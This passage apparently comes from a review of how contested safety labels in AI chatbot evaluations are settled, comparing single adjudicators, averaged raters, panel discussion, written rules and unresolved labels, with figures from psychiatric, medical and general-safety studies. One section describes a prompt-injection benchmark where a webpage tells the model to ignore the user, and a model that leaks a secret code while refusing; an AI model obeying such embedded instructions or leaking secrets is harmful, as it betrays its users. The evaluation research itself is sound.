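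*Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest use of a model as adjudicator among these studies. Three models labelled 32,000 outputs, and an AI adjudicator settled the 6,438 most serious disagreements, such as whether a reply had helped with a harmful goal. The adjudicator followed a fixed written guide and had to quote evidence for each ruling, which makes its decisions easier to check. But it saw the three earlier labels, so it could have followed them where a blind reviewer would have disagreed.

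Two people then labelled 400 of the outputs without seeing the models' labels, and a third settled their differences. The final labels matched these human labels 76.5% of the time on whether a reply gave unsafe help (kappa 0.53), and 40.4% of the time on a five-level safety score. Wang and colleagues deliberately included many borderline cases in the sample, so agreement across all 32,000 outputs is probably higher. The audit covers the labelling process as a whole, so it does not show whether the adjudicator did better than a majority vote would have.

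They did, however, measure how much adjudication changed their main result, much as researchers have done for endpoint committees. They were testing whether models respond less safely when a risky request contains more specific details. On a scale from 0 to 4, the added detail lowered the average safety score by 0.50 when they used majority votes and median scores, and by 0.44 when they used the final labels. Adjudication made the effect about an eighth smaller but did not change the conclusion.

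Whether the smaller estimate is closer to the truth depends on how often the adjudicator was right when it overruled the majority. People could test this by labelling a random sample of those cases blind and counting how often they agreed with the adjudicator and how often with the majority. Apart from the two replies checked in *Before You Continue*, none of these studies reports such a test.

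## Whether senior experts agree about model conversations

An expert's ruling improves a contested label only if it depends more on the reply than on which expert the evaluators asked. Evaluators can check this by having several experts rate the same replies separately. In studies that did this, experts agreed fairly well when they answered narrow questions under a shared written rule, but poorly when each had to decide what a good reply requires.

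### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues found some of the lowest agreement. They invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists with 4 to 13 years of clinical experience separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

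The table gives the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's score, along with each psychiatrist's average:

| Factor | Reliability of one rater | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
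| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By the usual convention, values below 0.40 are poor. The psychiatrists also didn't clearly distinguish all eight factors. Their scores for severity and likelihood of harm were strongly correlated (0.91), as were Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries (0.90).

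The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones. The average distance between a psychiatrist's score and the mean of the three was 0.60 points for replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. In their abstract, they call suicide and self-harm the most divisive category, but the distance for hallucinations was marginally larger. The differences between topics were small. Suicide and ADHD were 0.14 points apart (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26), and each topic had only 36 replies.

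Jafari and colleagues describe the direction of the harm scores in two contradictory ways. In their results, they treat a higher score as more harm, and conclude that Rater C found the replies more harmful and less adequate than the other two psychiatrists did. But in the scoring guide, which the psychiatrists had beside every reply, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. If Rater C followed the guide, this psychiatrist was the strictest of the three on empathy and boundaries but the most lenient on harm, and so was not uniformly negative about the replies.

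### What a sole adjudicator would have decided

If an evaluation had sent all 360 replies to one psychiatrist and failed any that scored below 3 on boundaries, the failure rate would have depended heavily on which psychiatrist it used. Rater A scored every reply between 3 and 5, so none would have failed. Rater C gave 332 replies a 2, so at least 92% would have failed.

Raising the pass mark to 4 would narrow the gap but not close it. Rater A gave a 4 to 170 replies and averaged 3.82, which implies about 128 scores of 3. Rater A would therefore fail about 36% of replies, and Rater C would still fail at least 92%.

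Neither psychiatrist's rulings on boundaries would help much in comparing the four models. With a pass mark of 3, Rater A would pass every reply, and Rater C would pass at most 28 in total. Although Rater C is the stricter of the two on boundaries, the averages suggest that a company that appointed Rater C would probably report the fewest harmful replies, and one that appointed Rater B would probably report the most.

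A rater who is equally strict with every model does not affect a comparison of the models' average scores. But the psychiatrists' disagreement varied by model. On boundaries, their scores for GPT-5 were an average of 0.92 points from the mean, compared with 0.76 for Grok-4, the next highest. Perhaps Raters A and B liked how GPT-5 handled its role, but Rater C gave it a 2. In that case, the choice of psychiatrist would also change the size of GPT-5's lead.

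### How much of the disagreement could be settled

Jafari and colleagues did not test their conclusion that more calibration or adjudication could not resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. The psychiatrists did not meet after the ratings to discuss the replies they disagreed on, and nobody adjudicated those replies. The 90-minute calibration session took place before the ratings and used other replies.

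The researchers also chose three psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treat. This suits their stated aim of an "existence proof", which needs only one case of serious disagreement among qualified people, but it makes the study a poor guide to how much a typical panel would disagree. And because each philosophy was represented by only one psychiatrist, we can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that person's habits.

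The main evidence that the differences were principled comes from interviews held after the ratings. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision and may construct a justification afterwards. Rater C's account of wanting an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI is still fairly convincing, because it fits the scores.

Some of the disagreement may also come from raters being inconsistent with themselves, which the study could not measure because no rater scored the same reply twice. Such inconsistency can be substantial in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had called atypical, a borderline category, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

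#### A constant difference in strictness

The agreement statistics make the psychiatrists' views look more opposed than they were. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used is:

reliability = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Suppose one rater scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. They rank the replies identically, but the second rater is two points stricter. The variance between replies is 1, the variance between raters is 2 and there is no residual variance, so reliability is 1/3, which counts as poor. Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores would be 0, and a wider gap between the raters would make it negative.

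Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.20 for boundaries and interpret it as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. They add that when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But Rater C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so a 4 from Rater A barely changed the chance of a 2 from Rater C. The pattern looks like a large constant gap between the two psychiatrists' scores, with little sign that they ranked the replies in opposite orders.

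The published averages allow a rough correction for the gap in strictness between raters. On boundaries, they give a between-rater variance of 0.82. Removing it would raise the reliability from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how widely Rater B's scores varied. So the gap in strictness explains why the reliability is so close to zero, but the psychiatrists would still have agreed poorly about which replies handled boundaries better.

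All three psychiatrists also gave average scores of about 4 or more on the harm factors, so the replies may not have differed much in how dangerous they were. Reliability is low when there is little real variation between the items being rated. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) gives this explanation for an intraclass correlation of −0.15 between two experts whose quality ratings differed by only 0.67 points on average.

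#### The missing rule about disclaimers

The scoring guide could support either side of the dispute over whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never says it comes from an AI matches half of each description. Rater C gave more weight to the missing disclaimer and Rater A to the referral.

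Two yes-or-no questions would probably have removed most of this disagreement: does the reply say that it comes from an AI, and does it recommend professional help? Somebody would still have to decide whether a reply that recommends help but doesn't mention being from an AI should pass. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk scoring guide, settles this in advance. It classes a missing reminder as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so a clinician who considers the omission serious has to record it as minor. The rule makes clinicians' labels consistent, but it is a value judgement, and their agreement doesn't show that it is right.

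Raters A and C were 1.24 points apart on empathy. A written rule would be harder to find there, because people can check whether a reply contains a particular sentence more easily than whether it is warm enough.

### Why other experts agreed more

Clinicians have agreed more closely in several other studies of health conversations. Bentley and colleagues tested VERA-MH with six clinicians. In *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues had three clinicians judge replies to users in crisis against yes-or-no criteria written for each conversation, such as whether the reply offered a particular crisis service. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, a large test set in which physicians decided whether replies to medical questions met written criteria. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate replies in its tests of sensitive conversations as desirable or undesirable.

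| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians, three per conversation | Four-way ratings based on a 30-item form | Alpha 0.77 |
| Rein and colleagues | Three clinicians | Specific yes-or-no criteria | Kappa 0.64 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Yes-or-no criteria, many of them evaluative | 77.5% of cases unanimous, kappa about 0.37 |
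| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71–77%, no kappa given |
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Five-point scores on eight factors | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

The kappa for HealthBench is roughly calculated from the share of criteria that physicians marked as met (77%). The statistics in the last column are not interchangeable, but the differences are too large to come from method alone.

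OpenAI's experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies, but their agreement percentages are hard to interpret because the corresponding kappa depends on how many replies were undesirable. Agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48 if half of the replies were undesirable, but 0.19 if one in five were. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair". It selected the conversations to be difficult, so its experts might agree more often about ordinary ones.

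#### Narrower questions

Experts may agree more when the question is narrower, which is the easiest explanation to test. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same emotional-support replies on three qualities. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Because the experts and replies were the same, any real difference in agreement must come from the quality being judged, but the sample was small and the intervals around the kappas are wide.

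*VERA-MH* likewise attributes agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and judge models to narrower questions and a fixed order of steps. It did not compare the new form with the old one in a controlled test, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

Raters may not need to be senior if experts have helped develop the criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes criteria that clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop for judging replies to users with psychosis. Raters who were not specialists reached "substantial agreement" when they applied these criteria.

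Yes-or-no labels are not enough to produce agreement. If Jafari and colleagues had converted the boundaries scores to pass or fail with a cutoff of 3, Raters A and C would have agreed on at most 28 of 360 replies, or 8%. The label also has to be specific enough that both raters look for the same thing.

*DistressBench* shows how one unstated rule can lower agreement even on specific criteria. Its clinicians agreed least often, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Rein and colleagues attribute this to the criteria not specifying whether the reply had to name the distress or could simply show understanding of it. The dispute over disclaimers is very similar, and a sentence in the instructions could settle either one.

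A reply can satisfy every narrow criterion and still be poor. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that they have only weak evidence that their total score tracks clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply was adequate. They also tried having clinicians label each turn of a conversation separately, but the labels were too unreliable to use.

Comparing two replies may be easier than scoring one. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) reports that clinicians who chose between replies agreed more often about which was safer than about which they preferred overall. But in Jafari and colleagues' study, the two harm factors were among the least reliable. Comparison reduces the effect of differences in strictness, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply.

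#### Who the raters were

The six clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They trained together and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. This is good practice for producing consistent labels, but it also teaches the clinicians a standard that others may not share. Clinicians from elsewhere might agree with one another less, or agree on a different standard.

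In their data, the psychologist was outvoted on seven of the 450 items, so making the psychologist the sole adjudicator would have changed fewer than 2% of the labels. The other two raters of each conversation, who were counsellors or therapists, were outvoted on 106 items between them, or 53 each on average. Making one of them the sole adjudicator would have changed about 12% of the labels.

The contrast with the boundaries scores is sharp, but neither result is typical of experts. Two psychologists shared the work in Bentley and colleagues' study and may have been unusually close to the group's standard. Even with a detailed form, clinicians disagreed 34% of the time on whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care.

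HealthBench has far more raters and gives a better idea of how much strictness varies. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in 60,896 verdicts, and they conclude that individual differences are small. The differences are not that small for a failure rate, because they correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians said a criterion was met. An average physician would find about 24% of criteria unmet, compared with 31% for a physician one standard deviation stricter and 18% for one who was one standard deviation more lenient.

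They attribute most of the remaining variation, 81.8% of the total, to how individual physicians respond to individual cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because their analysis has no separate term for the quality of each reply. The 81.8% therefore also includes real differences between good and bad replies, on which physicians often agreed.

Their more useful finding is that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. Where the uncertainty was purely medical, meaning that no further detail from the user would resolve it, they split on 13.4%. An evaluation could therefore prevent some disagreement by giving raters fuller conversations, though missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed most often, at 30%, on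 criteria about seeking context, which resemble the question of whether the chatbot in the helpline conversation should have asked about suicide.

### Experts and the crowd on general safety

Outside health care, an early measurement comes from DICES, a set of deliberately provocative conversations with a chatbot. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had 123 people in the United States rate all 350 conversations in one part of the set, and dropped 19 raters for careless work. Separately, one of Google's in-house safety experts labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label.

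The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. Replacing the crowd with the expert would raise the failure rate by 26 percentage points. The experts may have recognised dangers that the crowd missed. They also wrote the raters' guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter company standard. Because they verified a label that a colleague had already given, their approval is weak evidence that five experts working separately would have agreed.

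Oesterling and colleagues later looked for the causes of such differences. They trained a simple model to imitate each rater's labels, then compared its rules with those of a model trained on the expert labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply, so an expert can fairly overrule them.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The expert labels treat both as safe, but the policy did not clearly cover either, so the experts were making their own judgment. Anyone who scores a model against their labels adopts that judgment without seeing that the policy was unclear.

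Rival philosophies are probably not the usual cause of disagreement in DICES. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters did not divide into opposed camps over most of the dataset's conversations.

Later datasets use smaller groups of trained annotators. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), 12 people labelled conversations with a language model for a broad range of risks. Each conversation received at least three labels, and the annotators agreed about 74% of the time. OpenAI's clinicians agreed at almost the same rate, but the tasks and the mix of cases differ too much for a close comparison.

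Agreement can vary even under a single rule. In *Before You Continue*, the annotator who checked the labels on time-limit warnings agreed with them more on a second set of replies (kappa 0.71) than on the main test set. Agreement was lowest where the user had broken no rule and the chatbot had nothing to warn about.

### Agreement on the cases that reach an adjudicator

Most of these figures cover all the cases in a study, but an adjudicator usually sees only the contested ones. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems reason about patients' records, suggests that experts agree less on contested cases. Pairs of clinicians independently reviewed 25 cases, and their agreement fell fastest where the language models that produced the provisional answers had disagreed. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the same cases being hard for both models and clinicians.

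A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about contested conversations. Suppose two experts agree on 95% of 900 clear conversations and 60% of 100 contested ones. They agree on 91.5% overall, but if one of them adjudicated the contested conversations, the other would have ruled differently on 40 of them.

Agreement between adjudicated labels and the original raters does not measure whether senior experts agree with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians' verdicts had an agreement score of 0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement. The adjudicated labels scored 0.858 with one physician and 0.898 with the other. This increase is largely automatic, because when two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, any ruling agrees with one of them.

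A judge model's measured accuracy can also depend on which expert it is compared with. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines, judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They showed only slight to fair agreement, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct. Doctors in one stroke trial showed similarly low agreement on whether a treatment had caused an adverse event.

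The same paper separates questions where a disagreement means that someone has made a mistake, such as whether a medical note preserved an emergency instruction, from questions where clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether the note is complete enough. In the helpline conversation, whether the chatbot asked about suicide is a question of the first kind, and whether its failure to ask made the reply unsafe is one of the second. To find out how much answers to the second kind depend on the adjudicator, evaluators can give a sample of such cases to another expert who has not seen the first one's rulings.

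## One senior reviewer, a panel, or a label left unresolved

Four raters split two to two on the helpline conversation. To settle its label, evaluators can ask one senior reviewer, average several reviewers' scores, have a panel discuss it, or write a rule that any rater can apply. They can also leave the label unresolved and report how much the result depends on it. Averaging and discussion can correct raters' mistakes, but neither reliably settles a dispute about what a safe reply requires.

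### How much averaging helps

A reviewer's score depends on the reply, but also on the reviewer's own strictness and preferences (the rater effect) and on random inconsistency. When one reviewer decides, the whole rater effect goes into the label. When several reviewers score the reply separately and evaluators average the scores, strict and lenient reviewers partly offset each other. For k reviewers chosen at random:

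variance of the rater effect in the average = variance for one reviewer / k

Averaging k reviewers divides the standard deviation of their strictness by the square root of k. In HealthBench, physicians' strictness had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. Averaging three physicians would cut this to 3.8 points, and averaging eleven to 2.0.

A larger test set does not have the same effect. Random slips tend to cancel out over many conversations, but a reviewer applies the same standard to each one. A reviewer who thinks a chatbot must ask about suicide would fail all six disputed replies in the invented set of 100 conversations, and about 60 in a set ten times as large.

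The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from r, the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, r was 0.269 across all eight factors. The formula gives 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525, for the average of all three, which is the figure they report. Reaching 0.80 would take about eleven psychiatrists for every reply, and far more for some of the factors:

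| What the psychiatrists scored | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |

The last column is only approximate, because three psychiatrists reveal little about how much psychiatrists in general differ. But few evaluations could afford even eleven reviewers, and a more specific scoring guide, such as VERA-MH, may improve reliability more than adding reviewers would.

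### Why more reviewers cannot settle a dispute about standards

The formula treats every difference between reviewers as error around a shared value. That is reasonable when reviewers overlook things or use the scale a little differently, but less so when they disagree about what they should be measuring.

Suppose 60% of qualified clinicians would fail the helpline reply because the chatbot never asked about suicide, and 40% would pass it. A single reviewer chosen at random fails it 60% of the time. A majority of three fails it 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The label becomes more predictable as the panel grows, but it shows only which view is more common. That also depends on where the evaluators recruit. If they hire everyone from a clinic that trains its staff to ask about suicide directly, nearly all the reviewers may fail the reply.

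Averaging scores has a related problem. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 for boundaries and another gives it 2, the average is 3. Jafari and colleagues call such averages "arithmetic compromises" that match no expert's clinical judgement. A compromise can be a reasonable policy, but nobody has said what this one requires of a chatbot, so a developer whose chatbot scores 3 can't tell whether adding a reminder that the user is talking to an AI would help.

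### A benchmark labelled by one person

Reynolds (2026) made every decision in the benchmark described in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*. The benchmark tests whether models can distinguish an instruction from text that merely contains one, such as a webpage that tells the model to ignore the user. Reynolds wrote the 18 test items and the expected answers, then labelled all 54 replies from three models, judging 36 to be full successes, 11 partial successes and 7 failures. Reynolds presents this as a pilot and plans an independent review of the same replies, but has not yet run it.

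A second adjudicator might have caught a problem with the label on one item. The item gave two conflicting instructions about which colour to output, then told the model to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds expected the model to point out the ambiguity, but two models answered "BLUE" and one answered "GREEN", and Reynolds attributed all three answers to a lack of capability. Reynolds now considers this the weakest label in the pilot, because choosing one of two readings does not show that a model is unable to do the task. The expected answer will stay in place until the independent review, because changing it after seeing the replies would break the benchmark's rules.

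Having only one adjudicator also makes it hard to score judge models. Reynolds ran three judge models, each with and without the expected answers, and none of the six runs recognised more than two of the 11 partial successes. The judges may well be bad at recognising partial success, but as Reynolds acknowledges, the pilot cannot show who is right when a judge and the author disagree.

### What panels find when they talk

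Discussion lets one reviewer point out evidence that the others missed, which averaging their labels can't do. The best-known example is *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), in which three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three gave the same grade.

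Each specialist working alone had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases with a final grade of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only in discussion.

These percentages favour the panel because its final grade counts as correct by definition. The reasons for the changes are better evidence. Three other eye doctors had graded the same photographs, and a specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority vote differed from the panel's grade. The most common reason, in 36% of cases, was that the doctors had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In another 20%, an artefact such as a speck of dust on the lens caused the error. A doctor who overlooked a bulge can usually see it once a colleague points to it. Similarly, a rater who missed the woman's remark that everyone would manage better without her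 would notice it as soon as someone read it aloud.

The specialists in the eye study started with different ideas of where one grade ended and the next began, and they agreed on more precise definitions as they talked. Some of the 11.9% may therefore reflect a new definition rather than disease that a majority had missed. The panel discussed only disagreements, so any sign of disease that all three specialists missed stayed out of the ground truth.

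Later work suggests that a panel doesn't need to meet in person. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared face-to-face discussion with an online system in which specialists reviewed the images in their own time. Four online panels agreed closely with the face-to-face procedure, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. The panels that used a checklist of visible features needed fewer rounds to reach agreement.

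#### Disagreements that discussion could not resolve

Other researchers have asked which disagreements a discussion can resolve. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), 316 online workers did one of two tasks. Some judged whether a product review was sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place, which had a written definition and, for 25 sentences, a known answer. The procedure had four stages:

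1. Each worker labelled the cases alone.
2. The researchers formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed its cases in a text chat under made-up names.
3. After a second round of discussion, each worker voted again in private and could answer "irresolvable".
4. Only then did the workers see one another's final votes.

On the sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussion. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without a discussion, one after seeing how other workers had voted, and neither improved detectably. These groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit. *Cicero* (2019) found that live discussion on the same kind of task raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that allowed less back-and-forth.

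Groups were less likely to reach agreement through discussion when workers said that the case was subjective, its definition was vague or the evidence conflicted. The helpline conversation has at least the first two problems unless the evaluators have a rule about asking.

Trained experts with a detailed rulebook also fail to settle many cases. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 36 experts in reading sleep recordings, who worked in panels of three. Each panel classified every 30-second window of one patient's overnight recording into one of five stages of sleep or waking. Panel members disagreed at first on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. After three rounds, in which each expert had to cite a rule for every decision, 1,667 were still unresolved, or 37% of the disputed windows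 and 16% of the total.

The strongest predictor of a lasting disagreement was whether the experts differed over the presence of a particular feature, such as slow brain waves. Citing the same rules did not help when one expert saw the feature and another didn't. The discussions significantly reduced the measured share of dreaming (REM) sleep, which doctors use in diagnosis. The experts trusted the revised labels more than their own first ones. But the study had no independent measure of sleep stage, so it can't show that the revised labels were more accurate.

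#### Whether the most senior voice wins

Before the main sleep study, the researchers watched three technologists settle disagreements in a hospital meeting. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert, and a later video call had similar problems. The researchers therefore hid the experts' identities in the main study and replaced conversation with written reasons.

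This evidence shows that deference can happen but not how often, because it comes from one panel and less than three hours of discussion. The main study had no face-to-face panels for comparison. Its panels resolved more of their disagreements when members had different credentials, but members could not see one another's credentials, so deference to a title cannot explain that result.

The study of online workers tested for pressure from the majority. Groups that began with a two-to-one split were about as likely as not to end with the original majority's answer. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, but the other outcomes included leaving the case unresolved, so the majority could still have won most of the cases that groups did resolve.

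They also found that groups in which one member wrote much more than another resolved more cases and were more often correct when they did. Perhaps the members who wrote more had understood the definition and explained it to the others. On a question with no known answer, evaluators would struggle to tell whether a member had persuaded the others by explaining the definition or by being forceful.

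Recording each reviewer's vote before the discussion lets evaluators see whether one forceful person tends to win, though it doesn't prevent that. Suppose a panel has one senior psychiatrist and two junior ones. The evaluators can count how often both junior members switched to the senior member's label after first disagreeing with her. If they nearly always did, the panel produced almost the same labels as she would have alone, using three people instead of one. She may have been right each time, and written reasons help evaluators judge this because they show whether she pointed to a line in the conversation or only said that experience suggested the reply was fine.

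Blind first votes also let evaluators compare the discussed label with a majority vote, as Krause and colleagues did. Without those first votes, nobody could have calculated that discussion added 11.9% of the cases. Private final votes, as in the study of online workers, add some protection against conformity because nobody can wait to see how the others vote.

### A written rule in place of a senior reviewer

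Evaluators can also have an expert write the rule and other people apply it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels on subjective questions. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, and their differences stay in the data. In prescriptive labelling, all annotators apply one stated view, whether or not they share it.

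They tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference. People who received it seem to have relied on their own views instead, and the same could happen when evaluators ask whether a reply was "safe" and explain the term in one sentence. The detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement without any senior reviewer, but higher agreement does not show that they define hate speech well.

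Röttger and colleagues warn against datasets that neither record a range of views nor apply one view consistently. A senior reviewer who rules without a written policy can easily produce such a dataset. The label records one person's view, but the evaluation uses it as a standard for everyone. A written policy still contains somebody's values, but outsiders can read it and object to it.

For the helpline conversation, the rule might require a chatbot to ask directly about suicidal thoughts when a user suggests that others would be better off without her. All four raters could then fail the reply, including the two who had passed it. The rule would not settle how to rate a reply to a user who says he is tired of everything. Röttger and colleagues accept that such gaps are inevitable and that raters fill them with their own judgement. In their prescriptive approach, disagreement is a signal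 to check whether a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need more detail.

A panel can help fill gaps in the guidelines. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), people discuss a disputed case as they would in adjudication, but then write a guideline for similar cases instead of ruling only on that one. If the panel decides what "tired of everything" requires, its decision can settle the labels for dozens of conversations. Someone then has to check existing labels against the new guideline. When the retina specialists found that some of them had been using the wrong distance to judge swelling near the centre of the eye, they went back over every photograph that might show such swelling.

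Separate labels can remove some disputes. In Reynolds's pilot, one model refused to reveal a secret code but repeated the code while explaining its refusal. It is hard to say whether that reply was "safe", but it clearly both refused and leaked the code. Raters of the helpline reply could likewise record what it offered and what it left out, and evaluators could then apply whichever rule they choose.

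Raters don't always follow a rule that conflicts with their habits. Reynolds cites an experiment in which judge models received modified definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of their labels, but the judges changed only about 5%. Evaluators could test human raters the same way, by changing one clause of the policy and seeing whether the right labels change.

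### Leaving the label unresolved

Some labels should stay unresolved, at least until somebody finds more information or chooses a rule. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to know what someone meant, from vagueness, where a concept has no clear definition. In the helpline conversation, the woman's earlier messages might clarify what she meant, but someone would still have to define what counts as a safe reply.

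Reynolds's planned review would require adjudicators to decide, before they rule, whether a disagreement came from a labelling mistake, missing context, a badly written test item or a conflict between criteria. Cases they could not settle would stay in the benchmark with a note explaining why.

#### Scoring against uncertain labels

Treating a contested label as certain can make a system look better than it is. Stutz, Webster and colleagues studied this in dermatology, where specialists often list different possible conditions for the same photograph (*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, 2023). They attribute some of the uncertainty to unreliable labelling, which more or better raters could reduce, and the rest to the photograph itself, which does not contain enough information. Their method generates many plausible versions of the ground truth, scores the system against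 each and averages the scores. This approach resembles the second reading of rejected hospitalisations in PARAGON-HF.

A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023), gives a sense of the size of the problem. It studies systems that list several possible skin conditions and are calibrated so that the list includes the right one a set share of the time. When the researchers calibrated a system to 72% using majority-vote labels, it fell short by 10% on average against the experts' individual labels.

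Uncertain labels can also make a good judge look bad. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when experts are very unsure of an answer, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose three experts set the label by majority vote and a fourth, equally good expert is scored against it:

| Share of experts who would call the reply unsafe | How often the fourth expert matches the label | How often a coin toss matches it |
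|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

A judge model's score on the most contested cases is therefore almost useless as a measure of its ability. The paper recommends reporting results separately for cases with more and less certain answers. A developer could give a judge's accuracy on unanimous cases, three-to-one splits and two-two splits. Low accuracy on the unanimous cases would be worrying, unlike accuracy near 50% on the two-two splits.

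Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, go further by asking raters for every label they consider reasonable instead of making them choose one. The two-two split over the helpline reply could mean that two raters are sure it was safe and two are sure it was not. It could also mean that all four find both labels defensible and picked one because the form required it. Under the new question, each label would get support from two raters in the first situation and from all four in the second.

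Evaluators can then compare a judge model's set of reasonable labels with the raters' sets. In tests with nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that using the usual agreement measures, which are based on forced choices, led to the selection of worse judges for practical uses such as filtering content. This is a good reason to change how evaluators choose a judge model, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot is safe enough to release.

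### When a release decision needs a yes or no

One objection to leaving labels unresolved is that a company eventually has to decide whether to release a chatbot, and a safety limit is useless if nobody can tell whether the model has met it.

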